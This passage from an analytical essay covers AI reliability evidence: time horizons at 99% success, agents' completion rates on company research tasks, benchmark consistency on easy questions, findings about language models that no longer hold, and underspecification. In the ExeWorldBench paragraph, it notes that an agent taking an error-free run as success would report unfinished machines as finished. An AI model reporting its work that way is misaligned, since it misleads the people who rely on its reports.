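| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

The two curves agree at 50% and differ by a factor of four at 99%, so the 50% horizon alone leaves the 99% horizon very uncertain. Both 99% estimates may also be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Both 99% estimates fall in that range. An agent that fails 3% of half-hour tasks may also fail almost 3% of two-minute tasks, in which case it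 would not reach 99% reliability at any length in that range.

Directly showing with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below 1% would require it to complete about 300 tasks of similar length without a single failure. That is more tasks than Fithian's entire analysis includes, and a few faulty ones would be enough to obscure the result. Even estimates at 50% success depend on the choice of statistical model. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

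Even so, 99% reliability on long tasks may not be far away. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months and the curves kept their shape, the 99% horizon would reach 27 hours in 22 months assuming a constant error rate, or in 29 months assuming curves as steep as GPT-5's.

### From benchmark tasks to office work

Agents do less well on ordinary work than one might expect from a 27-hour horizon. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 25% for writing code that serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs.

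Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such company data with projections from METR's results. At 80% success, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections are extrapolations, not METR's measurements of the same models, and the companies decide what counts as a completed task. Even so, a gap this large is a reason not to apply a horizon from one set of tasks to another, as was the result of Serval's ledger experiment on a small scale.

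Part of the gap probably comes from how easily someone can check the result. Developers can much more easily train a model on tasks that a program can mark, such as coding and mathematics, than on tasks that call for judgement. For its update, METR also asked models to design new evaluations. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

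An automatic check can also test the wrong thing. In *ExeWorldBench*, Peng, Fang and colleagues (2026) had frontier models write programs that build moving 3D machines, including chains of up to 13 stages in which each stage must set off the next. Many programs crashed at first. After GPT-6 Astra repaired the technical errors, far more ran, but several models' scores for physical structure and motion rose only modestly. An agent that treats an error-free run as a sign of success would report many of these machines as finished.

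### Easy questions, asked again and again

Deployed models also make mistakes on short, easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, uses 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions.

The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, and they got at least one right answer in every family of prompts. But when a family counted only if the model was consistently right across all its versions and on repeated attempts, the five averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models solved about 80 percentage points fewer families consistently than it solved at least once.

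This measures consistency and does not test the effect of length, since every test is a single question and answer. Much of the drop also comes from compounding, since four attempts with independent error rates of 3% would all be correct only 89% of the time. A score below 90% therefore does not by itself show that small changes in wording confuse a model. It does show that a single attempt reveals little about a product that thousands of people will ask similar questions.

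The benchmark can't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text and symbols. Only three of the 136 families test basic arithmetic, and eight test following rules for manipulating symbols. The failures therefore mostly differ in kind from those on sums or sorting, and a model that carried out every algorithm perfectly could still miscount objects in an image.

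### Findings that no longer hold

Most of the evidence on deployed models comes from models that have since been replaced. To test how much this matters, Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and counted the finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained in September 2026.

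By that standard, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted, and 6% had become stronger. The expired findings include trouble counting letters, doing arithmetic in number bases other than ten, and finding facts in the middle of long texts. Trouble with instructions spread over several turns and with questions that require combining two facts had only weakened.

The failures that most resemble those of the small networks have faded fastest in large ones, while failures that depend on a conversation have persisted longer. A few examples can't establish a general pattern. The verdicts also describe an average trend, so a finding can be judged out of date while the effect remains strong in some models. A company that uses a small, cheap model may still have the problem.

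Queen and Zou repeated the original experiments with the same set-up, so they tested newer models at the sizes where older ones had failed. If GPT-4 failed at some length in 2023 and a current model succeeds there, the current model may still fail at ten times that length. An expired finding shows that the limit has moved, which is enough for many users because their inputs don't get longer with each new model.

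The finding that models abandon correct answers when challenged has also expired, which seems to conflict with the study of repeated falsehoods. Both results could hold if newer models keep a correct answer after one objection but abandon it after several, or if the seven models in the repeated-falsehoods study were more susceptible than most of the models Queen and Zou tested.

### Equal on the test set, different in use

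Underdetermination also occurs outside algorithmic tasks. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently in use. They trained groups of models for tasks including image recognition, medical imaging and language processing. Within each group, the models differed only in details such as the random seed. Image classifiers with almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs differed much more on pixelated ones. Models that were equally good at detecting an eye disease performed differently on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

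The sorting networks followed the same pattern, scoring equally on short lists and very differently on long ones. This supports the worry behind the prediction step, that a good test score doesn't establish how a model will behave on other inputs. But the prediction step also relies on failure on longer inputs being a sign of unreliability elsewhere, which underspecification doesn't imply. A model could do badly on long inputs and well on pixelated images, or the reverse.

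No study described so far tests whether success on longer inputs predicts robustness to other kinds of distribution shift. The nearest evidence comes from tests within a single task. In sorting, the length test exposed a weakness that also affected some short lists, whereas the Neural GPU passed its length test but failed on much shorter sums. Neither result is evidence about how models handle a change of topic, language or user. According to Chen, Wang and Qu, it is still an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability even on long tasks alone.

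A proper test would take many models that score equally well at the training lengths, rank them by their accuracy on longer inputs, and check whether the ranking predicts accuracy under a different shift, such as new wording or a new file format. Comparing commercial models would not be enough, because newer, larger models tend to be better at long inputs and at nearly everything else. The two accuracies would therefore rise together even if neither affected the other. Networks that differ only in their random seed avoid this problem. Researchers have already trained hundreds of them for addition and sorting, and would only need to test the same networks on a second kind of shift.
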